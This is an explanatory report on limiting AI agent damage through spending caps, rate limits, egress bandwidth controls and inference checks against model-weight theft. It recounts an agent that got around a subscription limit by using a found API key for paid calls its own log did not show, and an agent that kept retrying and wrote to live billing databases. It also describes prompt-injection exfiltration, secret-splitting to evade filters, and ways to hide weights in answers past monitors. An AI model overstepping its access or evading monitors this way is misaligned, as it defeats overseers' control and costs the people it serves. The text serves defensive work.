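Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, came closer to the original proposal. They divided each task into parts and gave each part a token budget based on the upper end of what normal runs had needed. Restarting a part does not renew its budget. On customer-service tasks with the model Qwen3.8-Flash, normal runs used about 179,400 tokens on average, with or without the budgets. The table shows the results for three attacks at their strongest, with the excess measured from that average.

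| Attack | Tokens without budgets | Tokens with budgets | Share of the excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool results | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 96% |
| Padding in several tool results | 274,700 | 212,800 | 65% |
| False timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 29% |

The budgets worked best against the attack that added most to normal use. Normal runs also hit a few errors and retry, so budgets that allow for this also let some false errors through, but those added only about a fifth to normal use. The budgets had a more serious drawback under the padding attack, where the share of tasks completed was 57% without them and 43% with them. A defence that ends runs early may therefore help an attacker who only wants to stop the work. None of the three attacks was the one in *Beyond Max Tokens*, and Chen and colleagues did not let the attacker adapt to the budgets.

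### The simulator and a real assistant

The original test leaves out several things that matter in practice. Its questions needed only one tool and very little work, so the normal figures were very small and the multiples very large. The simulated agent also had to write every useless passage itself, token by token.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, ran a similar attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and paid real prices for the models. Their malicious component was a "skill", a package of instructions and code that users install to add a feature. The attack multiplied input tokens by 2.7 to 16.4. One reason for the lower multiples is that an ordinary request already uses 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens, because the model reads the assistant's instructions and tool descriptions with every call. The agents also wrote short programs to produce the filler instead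 of writing it out themselves. DeepSeek V4 Flash did this early on, and its token consumption stayed below three times normal however much filler the skill specified.

The attack was still expensive despite the shortcut. In the strongest version, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote fewer than 1,300 tokens but read 218,697. Counting only output tokens, the main measure in the simulated test, would have missed nearly all of the cost. A request to Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about $1.01 under attack, compared with $0.19 normally, and failed to return the expected result. The normal figures come from comparable everyday requests, not the same task, so these comparisons are rough. Zhang and colleagues found larger differences when their own test program called commercial models. Their most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 at list prices, while no normal session in that comparison cost more than $0.025.

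The simulated test also counts an attack as stealthy if the final answer is right, but a person watching has other clues. The extra calls delayed one DeepSeek run by 24 seconds and one Gemini run by 56 seconds, and some chat windows display every call. Dong and colleagues note that a scheduled job may show nothing while it runs, so the only clues are in the logs and usage records.

### Slowing the guardrail itself

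Some operators place a second language model, called a guardrail, between the agent and its actions. The guardrail reads what the agent has read and the action it proposes, writes an analysis, and then allows or blocks the action. Every check uses tokens and takes time, and an attacker can make the guardrail use more of both.

*From Shield to Target*, by a different team (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), showed that text planted in a web page or file can make a guardrail write a much longer analysis before it reaches a verdict. The attacker doesn't need to control a tool. Eight guardrail models wrote 13 to 63 times as much as usual. OverThink and five other earlier attacks produced increases of at most 1.2 times, apparently because a guardrail treats an unrelated puzzle as one more thing to inspect. In complete agent systems, the longest delay was 148 times normal, and one check took over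 twelve minutes. When several agents shared a guardrail, the others had to wait about two minutes. A standard filter for malicious instructions gave the planted text a less than 0.1% chance of being an attack.

Cutting the guardrail off after a fixed time limits the cost, but it leaves the agent waiting to act without a verdict, whereas cutting off an ordinary agent loses the user an answer. The operator must therefore decide in advance whether to allow or block an action when its check times out. The team tried both defaults on ten online shopping tasks with a limit of 30 seconds. With "allow" as the default, the agent completed six tasks, but in one of them it submitted a payment after ten of the checks had timed out. With "block" as the default, the system refused 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks, compared with five when there was no attack. Ten tasks are too few for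 the success rates to mean much, but the operator faces the same choice whenever time runs out before the verdict.

*From Shield to Target* also found that more capable guardrails could be more vulnerable because they follow the planted structure more faithfully, but in one test GPT-4o-mini slowed down far more than DeepSeek-R1, a model built for reasoning. A safeguard that only produces a score is safer in this respect. The linear probe in Anthropic's weapons filter, for example, does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token and writes no analysis that planted text could prolong.

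## A runaway accounting agent and the design of spending caps

An agent can run up a large bill without being attacked. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from the Google-owned security company Mandiant, describes an agent that a global financial services provider used to resolve discrepancies in its accounting ledger. Churchill (2026) retells the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The agent came across a corrupted null value (the marker databases use for missing data), and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking a person, and every attempt led to more paid calls. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It could also write directly to the live billing databases, and it disrupted business transactions before anyone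 caught it.

None of this involved harmful text. A request to reformat a ledger entry is ordinary accounting, and the damage came from repetition, as it did with the €40 payment.

Security engineers call the general problem "unbounded consumption". In August, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) published a new edition of its ten most critical risks for language-model applications, drawing on thousands of real incidents. Unbounded consumption is sixth, up from tenth in 2025, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. A community of experts judged the ranking, so the rise doesn't measure how much more often the problem occurs. SC Media's *OWASP warns of 'unbounded consumption' risks in AI models* describes the 2025 entry as attackers overloading a model with queries, which leaves out cases like the accounting agent.

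### Counting calls, tokens or money

The agent's calls cost about $3.33 each ($50,000 / 15,000), and it made about 4.2 of them a second (15,000 / 3,600), so it spent nearly $14 a second. Both per-second figures are a little low, since it made more than 15,000 calls in less than an hour. A cap of $200 would have stopped it after 60 calls, or about 14 seconds.

The simplest cap limits the number of calls, but calls vary a lot in cost. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user compares two similar jobs, one with 360 sub-agents and one with 352 (a sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work). The first job's usage was 2.6 times the second's, apparently because each of its sub-agents started with a copy of a long conversation.

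Counting tokens is better, but tokens vary in price too. Vaughan (2026), in *The 272K Tripwire*, gives the July 2026 prices for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A million input tokens cost $5, or $0.50 if the provider still had them stored from an earlier call, and a million output tokens cost $30. If a request had more than 272,000 input tokens, the input price doubled and the output price rose by half for the entire request. With 10,000 tokens of output, a request with 270,000 input tokens therefore cost $1.65, and one with 275,000 cost $3.20. Under a token budget, the two would count almost the same. Counting money makes more sense, but it requires an up-to-date copy of the provider's price list.

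Money is still a poor measure of some of the damage. Under a $200 cap, the accounting agent could have made up to 60 calls, and each might have changed a live record. A separate limit on the number of records changed would address that directly. If the agent had instead been required to stop after three failed attempts at the same record, and each attempt took one call, the incident would have cost only $10. Churchill similarly argues that an agent should stop and pass the problem to a person when it meets an error it can't resolve. But a limit on failures requires someone to anticipate which failures to count, whereas a spending cap also works for failures that nobody thought of.

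### Reserving the cost before a call

The figure of 14 seconds holds only if the program enforcing the cap always has an up-to-date total of the agent's spending, and often it doesn't. If the agent had made one call at a time, each would have had to finish in a quarter of a second to reach that rate, so it probably had many running at once.

Suppose each call takes 12 seconds. At 4.2 calls a second, about 50 are in flight at any moment. If the program adds each call's cost only when the call finishes, only ten calls have been counted when the agent starts the 60th, so the total is about $33. The total reaches $200 after about 26 seconds, but by then the agent has started 49 more calls, whose cost brings the bill to $363. In general, if the cap is B, at most k calls are in flight, and each costs at most c, the bill can reach almost B + k·c.

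A late total is much worse than a few calls in flight. The table applies the same $200 cap to the same agent in four ways:

| How the program applies the cap | Calls made | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves the cost before each call | 60 | $200 |
| Adds the cost when a call finishes, 50 in flight | 109 | $363 |
| Reads a billing total that is five minutes old | about 1,310 | about $4,370 |
| Reads the bill the next day | over 15,000 | about $50,000 |

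To reserve the cost, the program works out the most that the next call could cost. It allows the call only if

money spent + money reserved + maximum cost of this call ≤ B,

and then adds that maximum to the reserved amount. When the call finishes, the program replaces the reservation with the actual cost. The check and the reservation have to happen as a single step, or two agents could both find the last $5 available and both spend it.

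A call's maximum cost can be far above its actual cost. GPT-5.6 could write up to 128,000 tokens in one answer, which is $3.84 of output on Sol. A call with 100,000 input tokens that turns out to need 2,000 output tokens costs $0.56, but the program has to reserve $4.34 for it. A $200 budget would allow only 46 such calls at once, even though together they would cost about $26. If the operator limits each answer to 4,000 tokens, the reservation falls to $0.62 and the budget allows 322 calls at once, but the limit cuts off any answer that needs to be longer.

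### One budget for many agents

Spending caps on individual agents add up quickly when one agent can start others. In *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (rulestack), a developer describes a single prompt to Anthropic's coding agent that ran for 23 hours. Twenty-two sub-agents used 2.34 billion of the 3.57 billion tokens, or about two thirds. If the main agent and each of the 22 sub-agents had a $200 cap, they could spend $4,600 in total. If sub-agents could start more sub-agents, total spending would have no upper limit.

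The usual solution is to make the main agent and its sub-agents draw on one total. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has offered this since June 2026. It counts tokens across all the threads of a job and aborts the job when the token budget runs out (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*). But one sub-agent stuck in a loop can then use up the money that the others need. To prevent this, the main agent can divide its own allowance. With $200, it might give ten sub-agents $15 each, keep $50 and take back whatever they don't use. The job still can't cost more than $200, and a stuck sub-agent wastes at most $15.

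A shared budget also needs a record of how much each job uses. In a forum thread called *Codex Credits Dissappearing*, someone who appears to be on OpenAI's staff acknowledged that users could not see which job had used up their allowance. On at least one account, a single job had used most of the weekly limit.

### Rate limits and the token bucket

A budget limits the total but not the speed. The most common way to limit speed is a token bucket, where "tokens" means credits instead of pieces of words. The credits can stand for calls, bytes or dollars. The bucket holds at most b credits and refills at r credits a second. If it held x credits at the last check, Δt seconds ago, it now holds

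x′ = min(b, x + r·Δt).

A call that costs c may go ahead if x′ ≥ c, and it leaves x′ − c in the bucket. Spending can't exceed b + r·T over any period of T seconds.

Suppose the accounting agent had a bucket of $20 that refilled at $60 an hour. It would have emptied the bucket with six calls in the first second or two, then had to wait 200 seconds for each new call. In the first hour it would have made 24 calls and spent $80. Left alone for a 60-hour weekend, though, it would have spent $3,620, so a rate limit doesn't replace a budget.

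With the rate limit added, the agent would take three hours to reach its $200 cap instead of 14 seconds, and a person could plausibly notice the problem in that time. The rate limit would also slow legitimate work. If the month-end accounts needed 50 such calls, they would take almost two and a half hours.

### Stopping, slowing down and raising the limit

Slowing an agent down is gentler than stopping it, and suits work that may well be legitimate, such as a research job that is taking longer than expected. It doesn't suit an agent that is damaging live records, because the agent would continue to damage them at the slower rate. Many operators will want to do both, for example by issuing a warning and slowing the agent at 80% of the budget, then stopping it at 100%.

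The agent shouldn't be able to work around the stop. The accounting agent treated a failed tool as a reason to try again, and an agent like that may treat a refused call the same way. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, describes a more inventive case. In July 2026, the developer's Codex session was working through a large batch of images and videos when it reached the limit of a subscription plan. It then wrote programs that did the remaining work through OpenAI's pay-per-use service, using a key from a configuration file in its working folder. The developer had told it to keep going until the batch was complete, and had not thought to forbid switching to the pay-per-use service.

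The programs cost about $453 in one day. The developer had set a monthly limit of $600 for the whole organisation, but the month's bill came to $812.47, so the limit seems to have worked as an alert instead of a stop. This is one user's account, although the post cites billing records in some detail. The subscription limit stopped the session from using the subscription but didn't cover a second way to pay. The agent's own log showed none of the paid calls, because separate programs had made them, so a monitor reading that log would not have counted them. The developer recommends separate keys for each service, kept where the agent can't read them, and budgets that the provider enforces on each key.

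Someone must be able to raise the limit, or long jobs will never finish. It shouldn't be the agent, since a stuck agent will generally ask for more. A person can do it, but people who receive frequent requests tend to approve them without looking. One participant in the forum discussion suggested requesting approval for a specific sum for a specific task, which limits the damage from a careless approval.

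A program can also raise the limit if it can verify progress, as in the test of long tasks by Zhang and colleagues. Such a program would not have raised the accounting agent's limit, because the agent had failed to correct the record.

### A limit has to cover the loop that repeats

Popular frameworks for building agents already include limits on the number of turns. Hou, Wang and colleagues examined how often developers leave a loop without such a limit in *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026). They collected 6,549 public code repositories for agents and built a tool that analyses the code without running it. The tool traces the routes by which the result of one model or tool call can lead to another call, including routes that the framework creates implicitly. It then checks whether each route has a firm limit.

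The tool found 340 candidate loops. A language model then screened out the ones that looked harmless, leaving 74 reports. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68 endless loops in 47 projects. Of the 68, 65 could run up the cost of model calls.

These loops could run forever, but the researchers did not show that they had done so in use. Still, the figure of 47 projects out of 6,549 (0.7%) is probably an underestimate, because the method leaves out cases where an agent makes no progress for reasons the code doesn't reveal. The accounting agent may have been one of these cases.

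The paper's most useful point is that a limit helps only if it applies to the loop that keeps repeating. Imagine an agent that writes a report in at most ten turns per draft, and a second agent that reviews each draft and sends it back if it isn't good enough. If the reviewer rejects the report 1,000 times, the writer can take 10,000 turns without exceeding its limit. The developer needs to limit the number of rejections. If the writer were allowed only five drafts, it would stop after at most 50 turns.

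Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* describes an outer loop, a mode of Codex that restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn until it reaches its goal. The company found that 52 of its 3,808 sessions used this mode and that they accounted for half of its input tokens.

A loop can also have a way to end and still have no limit. In 26 of the 68 cases, whether the loop ended depended on what the model wrote. For example, NVIDIA, the chipmaker, published a virtual assistant as a template for developers. If the model returned an empty answer, the assistant's code added a message asking for a real one and called the model again, with no maximum number of attempts. Retrying without a limit was the most common pattern, with 17 cases, and the accounting agent did the same.

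If the calls are billed to a key, a budget on that key counts every call made with it, whichever loop the call came from, so it is a good fallback for loops that developers miss. It is less useful when the calls are free. Five of the loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed could use up an outside tool's rate limit, which may cost nothing and still leave other programs unable to use the tool.

### Stolen credentials

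Sometimes the spending comes from criminals who run language models on other companies' cloud accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes these attacks, and Sugue (2026) summarises the findings in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. The attackers steal passwords or keys, some of them from public code repositories, and switch on model services in the victim's account. They then use the models themselves or sell access to others. One reseller charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and passed almost $1 million in costs to a single company. Some victims faced charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and in one case the attackers made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours.

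A text filter might catch some of what the criminals do with the models. It can't catch the theft itself, because a reseller's customer may be asking for help with a spreadsheet, and that request looks the same whether or not the access was stolen. A spending cap handles this better. At $100,000 a day, the attackers spend about $1.16 a second, a twelfth of the accounting agent's rate, and a daily cap of $200 would stop them in about three minutes.

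However, an attacker can get around a cap on each account by creating more accounts. One attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts, which are accounts for programs instead of people, and watched the victim's billing page to see how much the calls were costing. If each service account had its own $200 cap, every new one would have given the attacker another $200 to spend. A cap on the whole organisation would have counted their spending together. (Limits that span many customers' accounts are harder to get right; see the case of the copied model.) An intruder with permission to create accounts may also have permission to change the cap, so keeping the two permissions separate is safer.

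In several incidents, the victim had never used the model services that the attackers switched on. For such a company, the right cap is zero, and the first call is a reason to investigate. The researchers recommend setting spending caps and quotas for each model and treating any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident. Google Cloud's *New Mandiant special report AI risk and resilience* also suggests an alert for sudden changes in the ratio of input to output tokens. This could reveal a thief who stays below the cap but uses the models differently from the company's own staff.

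### Harm from the caps themselves

A cap that stops a runaway agent will also stop some useful jobs partway through, and half-finished work can be worse than none. Suppose the invoice agent from the first section pays the €40 to the paper supplier, and the cap stops it before it marks the invoice as paid. The next day it finds the same invoice unpaid and pays it again. The operator can avoid this by reserving enough of the budget for both the payment and the record before the agent starts either. Keeping back a small sum that the agent may spend only on finishing or undoing its current step also helps. This makes the cap slightly less strict, but is usually worthwhile when an agent changes records or moves money.

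Shared budgets have another problem, which is that anyone who can spend from one can use it up. If a company's customers share $200 a day of model use, a customer who spends as fast as the accounting agent did can lock everyone else out within 14 seconds. An attacker can shut down the service this way without breaking into anything.

The company could limit each customer to $10, so that an attacker would need 20 accounts to use up the $200. But if it has 100 customers, their limits add up to $1,000, and a busy day could still exhaust the budget. If it instead guaranteed each customer $2, nobody could lock anyone else out, but most of the money would go unused on a normal day and the heaviest users would run out early. Most companies will probably prefer something in between, such as a small guaranteed amount for each customer and a common pool for the rest.

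The same thing can happen by accident when the limit belongs to an outside service. DZone's *I watched an AI agent fabricate 47000 in expenses* describes an agent that called an outside service so often that the service's rate limit cut the company off. The company's checkout depended on the same connection and was down for 90 minutes on a Friday afternoon. Giving the agent its own limit, well below the service's, would have kept the checkout running.

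## Leaks in small pieces: passwords and model weights

Like a spending cap, a cap on outgoing data limits a loss without preventing it, and some secrets are small enough to fit under the cap. The weights of a large language model (the numbers it learned in training) take up a terabyte or more, so a thief has to move a lot of data. But an agent can send out a 256-bit cryptographic key, which is only 32 bytes, in a single web request.

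### A web page that makes an agent leak

Many assistants automatically fetch any web page mentioned in a conversation and pass its title, description and text to the model. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker hides instructions in such a page. The user asked only for a summary of the page, but the hidden text told the agent to send a secret from its working context to the attacker's server, as if this were a routine step.

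The team ran 480 trials with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Data reached the attacker's server in 423 of them (88.1%). In 95% of these, the agent's visible answer was harmless, so checking it would have found nothing. In 120 control runs with clean pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

The test favoured the attacker because the secret was in plain view in the agent's context and the agent had only minimal instructions of its own. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but they tested no other model, and developers now train models to resist planted instructions. The 88% is therefore a poor guide to how often a current assistant would leak. The 95% matters more, because a filter on the final answer doesn't examine the request that carried the secret.

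Half of the runs sent the secret whole and half split it into four pieces, one per request. Some data got out in 238 of the 240 unsplit runs and 185 of the 240 split ones, perhaps because the small model lost track of the longer instructions. Splitting made the leak much harder to recognise, though. The first request contained identifiable secret data in 97% of the unsplit runs and 26% of the split ones. (The paper also gives a figure for the first three requests together, which is lower than the figure for the first alone. Its own definition makes that impossible.)

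The team then tried several defences, with 30 runs each, all against the unsplit attack:

| Defence | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | 20 |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 30 |
| Warning and tags together | 17 |
| List of permitted destinations | 0 |
| Check for suspicious addresses and redirects | 0 |
| Search of requests for words such as "password" | 0 |
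| Search of requests for random-looking strings | 0 |

Some of the zeros are more convincing than others. The agent tried to contact the attacker in all 30 runs with the destination list, which blocked every attempt because the attacker's server wasn't on it. The check for suspicious addresses looked for words such as "collect", and the test attacker's address contained that word. The results for the two searches are odder, because a check on outgoing requests shouldn't change what the agent attempts. Yet the agent attempted to send the secret in only 7 of 30 runs with the word search and in none with the string search. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when a monitor is active, but they don't explain how it would detect the monitor.

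None of the defences was tested against the split attack, but the string search would miss four-character pieces. It flags values of more than ten characters whose Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied the characters are, exceeds 4 bits. A string of n characters has an entropy of at most log₂ n bits, so it needs at least 17 characters to exceed 4 bits, and a four-character piece can't exceed 2. The destination list would block the pieces just as it would the whole secret, because it doesn't check what a request contains.

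### Lists of permitted destinations

The invoice agent from the first section needs to reach a mail server, the accounts system and the bank. If the firm's network blocks every other connection, a hidden instruction to contact a stranger's server fails even if the model follows it.

The attacker then has to receive the data through an address on the list. Lan and colleagues mention hacked sites, abandoned subdomains that an attacker takes over, and open redirects, which are pages on a trusted site that forward visitors to any address. A program that checks only the first address misses the redirect, so it has to check every address in the chain.

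Services that anyone can use are a more ordinary problem. The invoice agent's mail server delivers to any address, so the agent could email a password to the attacker while connecting only to permitted machines. The firm would need a second list, of permitted recipients, and would have to update it for each new supplier. If a permitted file-sharing service lets anyone open an account, the attacker can open one and the agent could upload the password to it.

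Lists also suit some agents better than others. An invoice agent can work with a handful of addresses, but a research assistant has to read pages that nobody listed in advance. Making its browsing read-only doesn't prevent leaks, because a request to read a page can carry data in the URL. The assistant could ask its user to approve each new site, but Lan and colleagues point out that most users can't judge whether a supposed connection check is genuine.

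### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels data by origin and restricts where it may go. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, does this for agents by using two models and an ordinary program between them.

Suppose the office manager asks CaMeL to pay the week's invoices. The first model receives only that request. It writes a program that finds the invoices, extracts the supplier and amount from each, looks up the supplier's account number in the firm's records and makes the payment. The second model reads the invoices and fills in the suppliers and amounts, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's rules.

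If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the bank password to a stranger, the password isn't sent, because the program has no step that sends it and the second model, which reads the invoice, has no access to email. However, the hidden text could still make that model report €4,000 instead of €40. The label would correctly show that the amount came from an invoice, but this wouldn't expose the error, because genuine amounts also come from invoices.

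Labels also distinguish between identical pieces of text. Four characters of a password may be identical to a supplier's order code, so a filter must treat them alike, but their labels differ. The piece of password keeps its label however finely the agent splits it. Lan and colleagues propose a similar system that labels everything from the web as tainted, so a web page can't trigger a network request without further approval.

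But labels spread. Once a model has read a confidential email, anything it writes may depend on that email, so a strict system must treat all its later output as confidential. An agent that reads one such email in the morning might be unable to write to a supplier all day. FIDES, published later in 2025 by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, reduces this problem by storing tool results in variables that the main model can pass to other tools without reading. When the main model needs information about the contents, it can query an isolated model and restrict the form of the answer, for instance to yes or no.

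These restrictions make the agent somewhat less useful. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public test of agents that face planted instructions, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That seems a small loss for an agent with access to passwords, though somebody also has to write and maintain the rules for each tool.

Some leaks remain even then. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a program that takes a secret number and repeats a web request that many times. None of the requests contains the number, but the attacker can learn it by counting them. CaMeL's stricter mode prevents this by also labeling steps whose execution depends on a secret. An attacker may still learn something from how long the program takes or whether it fails.

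### Lampson's problem and the Orange Book

Leaks of this kind were already a concern in 1973, when Lampson asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how to stop a program from passing on the data it works with. For example, a customer might give confidential figures to a tax program whose owner wants to see them. Lampson observed that if the program leaks them, the customer will generally see no sign of it.

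The program could write the figures to a file that its owner can read, or encode them in the bill it sends to the customer. It could also use what Lampson called a covert channel, a feature of the system that nobody intended for communication. If the program alternates between heavy and light use of the processor, another program on the same machine can detect the slowdowns and read them as ones and zeros. Someone who counts an agent's web requests can read a message in much the same way.

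To close every covert channel, the operating system would have to hide all the program's effects on shared equipment, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. Lampson suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might choose the less demanding option of limiting how much the channels could carry. Course slides from Purdue University summarise Steven Lipner's 1975 conclusion that closing the ordinary channels has little effect on a system's efficiency, while closing the covert ones seems to slow it unreasonably.

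The US Department of Defense set numerical thresholds for covert channels in its 1980s computer security criteria, known as the Orange Book. It classed a channel of more than 100 bits a second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered channels below 1 bit a second acceptable in most settings, since removing them could be very expensive. It also recommended that systems be able to log the use of channels faster than one bit every ten seconds, so that administrators could notice a serious leak and respond.

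### Secret size against rate

A 256-bit key leaks in a little over four minutes at 1 bit a second, and in about 43 minutes at one bit every ten seconds. The Orange Book's thresholds make more sense for documents, which may have worried the Defense Department more because it had so many classified ones.

In general, a secret of S bits takes S/R seconds to leave at R bits a second. The table uses a model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each, or 8 × 10¹² bits:

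| Secret | At 1 bit/s | At 100 bits/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 4.3 minutes | 2.6 seconds | under a millisecond | under a microsecond |
| 100-kilobyte document | 9 days | 2.2 hours | 0.8 seconds | under a millisecond |
| A million customer records of 200 bytes | 51 years | 185 days | 27 minutes | 1.6 seconds |
| Trillion-parameter model | 250,000 years | 2,500 years | 93 days | 2.2 hours |

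A cap of 1 Mbit/s (a million bits a second) would give the model's owner three months to notice the theft of the model, but it would have no practical effect on the theft of the key. It would also delay the theft of the document by less than a second, even though the document could be worth a great deal to a competitor if it explains how to train the model.

To make a 256-bit encryption key take a year to leak, the owner would have to limit all outgoing information to about 0.7 bits a day. No useful agent could work under that limit, since a single yes-or-no answer can carry one bit. The thief may not need the whole key. A thief who has 200 of the bits has only 2⁵⁶ possible keys left to try, and specialised machines could already search that many in days in the 1990s.

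Changing the key works better than slowing the leak. If a key expires after an hour, a thief who leaks it at 1 bit a second has nearly 56 minutes left to use it. At 0.1 bits a second the thief has only about 17 minutes, and below 0.07 bits a second the key expires before it has completely leaked. The owner can also cancel a key on discovering the theft, which isn't possible with a copy of a model's weights.

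A stolen API key can also give someone access to a model without giving them its weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, describes how contractors at data-labelling companies got such a key in April 2026 by exploiting a flaw in a data collection platform. The key worked for several of Anthropic's models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which was accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Because the contractors never had the weights, they couldn't keep using the model once they lost access.

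If weights had leaked at 1 Mbit/s for those two weeks, a thief would have had about 15% of the trillion-parameter model. The cap would have kept the thief from getting the whole model, provided that someone noticed the leak as quickly as Anthropic noticed the stolen key.

### Caps on data leaving with the weights

Anthropic introduced such caps in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. Its announcement mentions more than 100 security controls and describes most of its examples as standard practice elsewhere, but it treats "egress bandwidth controls" as more unusual. These controls limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold model weights, and security systems can block unusual traffic.

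Anthropic described these controls as preliminary in the full report it published with the announcement. It aims to lower the limits until a thief would find it very hard to remove the weights before being detected, even after breaking into much of the rest of the system. The work also made unexpected traffic easier to spot, because engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why.

Anthropic gives no figure for the limits, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. Its February 2026 risk report claims only that the limits make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. According to ai.rud.is, the August report still lists the limits among ten main controls, but the public version redacts caveats about six of the ten without identifying them.

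The cap on outgoing data can't be lower than the traffic that has to leave. A cluster that only trains models may need to send very little, but servers that answer customers are harder to restrict. At four bytes a token, 1 Mbit/s allows about 31,000 tokens a second, which is far too little for a service with many millions of users.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An attacker who has taken over a server that answers customers could hide pieces of the model's weights in the answers, a technique called steganography. Where two words are almost equally likely to come next, the server chooses one to encode a 0 and the other to encode a 1. An accomplice poses as a customer, collects the answers and decodes them. Because the text looks normal, a perplexity filter, which flags improbable text, can miss the hidden data.

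*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether each answer is the one the model should have given. A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. Given the same model, prompt and seed, it should choose the same tokens again. A gateway records all three for each answer, and a separate, trusted server repeats a random sample of the calculations. This takes less time than generating the original answers because the server can check all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel.

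Even a server that isn't leaking data doesn't always reproduce its answers exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is chosen. If a server is leaking data through its token choices, some of those choices can therefore be mistaken for rounding errors.

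Rinberg and colleagues estimate how much data an attacker could hide without exceeding the honest variation. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. (The paper gives the traffic as "1000Gb" a day, but the example works only if that means gigabytes.) The calculation assumes that the attacker has no other way to get data out and can't predict which answers the trusted server will check.

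The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another, a large difference for a company that serves millions of answers. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) applied the 2025 rules to streams of 250 answers and raised an alarm at the first token that the rules classed as dangerous. The alarm went off on at least 98% of the honest streams for each of the four models tested. It also missed every stream from an attacker who didn't know the seed. However, the 2025 paper had left open how to combine results from many tokens, and a security team could have chosen a less sensitive alarm.

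Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead combine weak evidence from many answers, using a method that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1% if future honest traffic resembles the traffic used to set it up. In every stream, it caught the attacker who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knows the seed can work out where the near-ties are and hide data only there. With Qwen3-32B, the method still caught every stream that carried 0.026 bits per token, but with Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught no streams, even at 0.030 bits per token.

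Stealing weights at that last rate would be slow. A trillion-parameter model would need about 260 trillion tokens, or 260 days for a provider that serves a trillion tokens a day, even if every answer carried hidden data. The monitor would also have far more than 250 answers to examine. But 250 answers could carry about 2,100 bits, enough for eight 256-bit keys, if they averaged about 280 tokens, as honest answers in the test did. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method doesn't protect small secrets.

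The difference is even larger if the trusted server checks only a sample of the answers. Suppose it repeats 1% of them and detects every altered one among them. An attacker who needs to alter only one answer has a 99% chance of escaping detection, while an attacker who alters 1,000 has a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

Anthropic has started to build a check of this kind. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reported in October that a prototype was running on real customer traffic, checking that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company also began to sign all its internal token traffic cryptographically, which caught one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that the original aim was to detect attackers who modify a model after training, which is a different problem from stolen weights. A check may confirm that a text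 is consistent with the right weights without confirming that the server sampled each token correctly, as Rinberg and colleagues point out about some earlier methods. To catch hidden data, Anthropic's system would also have to check the random choices, and the company doesn't say whether it does.

### Ways around a bandwidth cap

The 93 days in the table is the time a thief would need to copy every parameter at 8 bits. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits before sending them halves the time to 46 days, and models often still work well at that precision. The thief might also settle for a smaller model, and one with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each would take only 33 hours.

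A cap on each server offers little protection if the attacker controls many servers. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server could send 1 Mbit/s, together they would leak a trillion-parameter model in about 13 minutes. The limit has to apply to the total, as with the sub-agents that shared one spending budget. That total may be hard to measure for a company that runs its models in several cloud providers' data centres. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post on Anthropic's safety policy, argues that weights are only as secure as the providers that host them. A provider's staff may be able to copy data by routes that the model's owner can't see.

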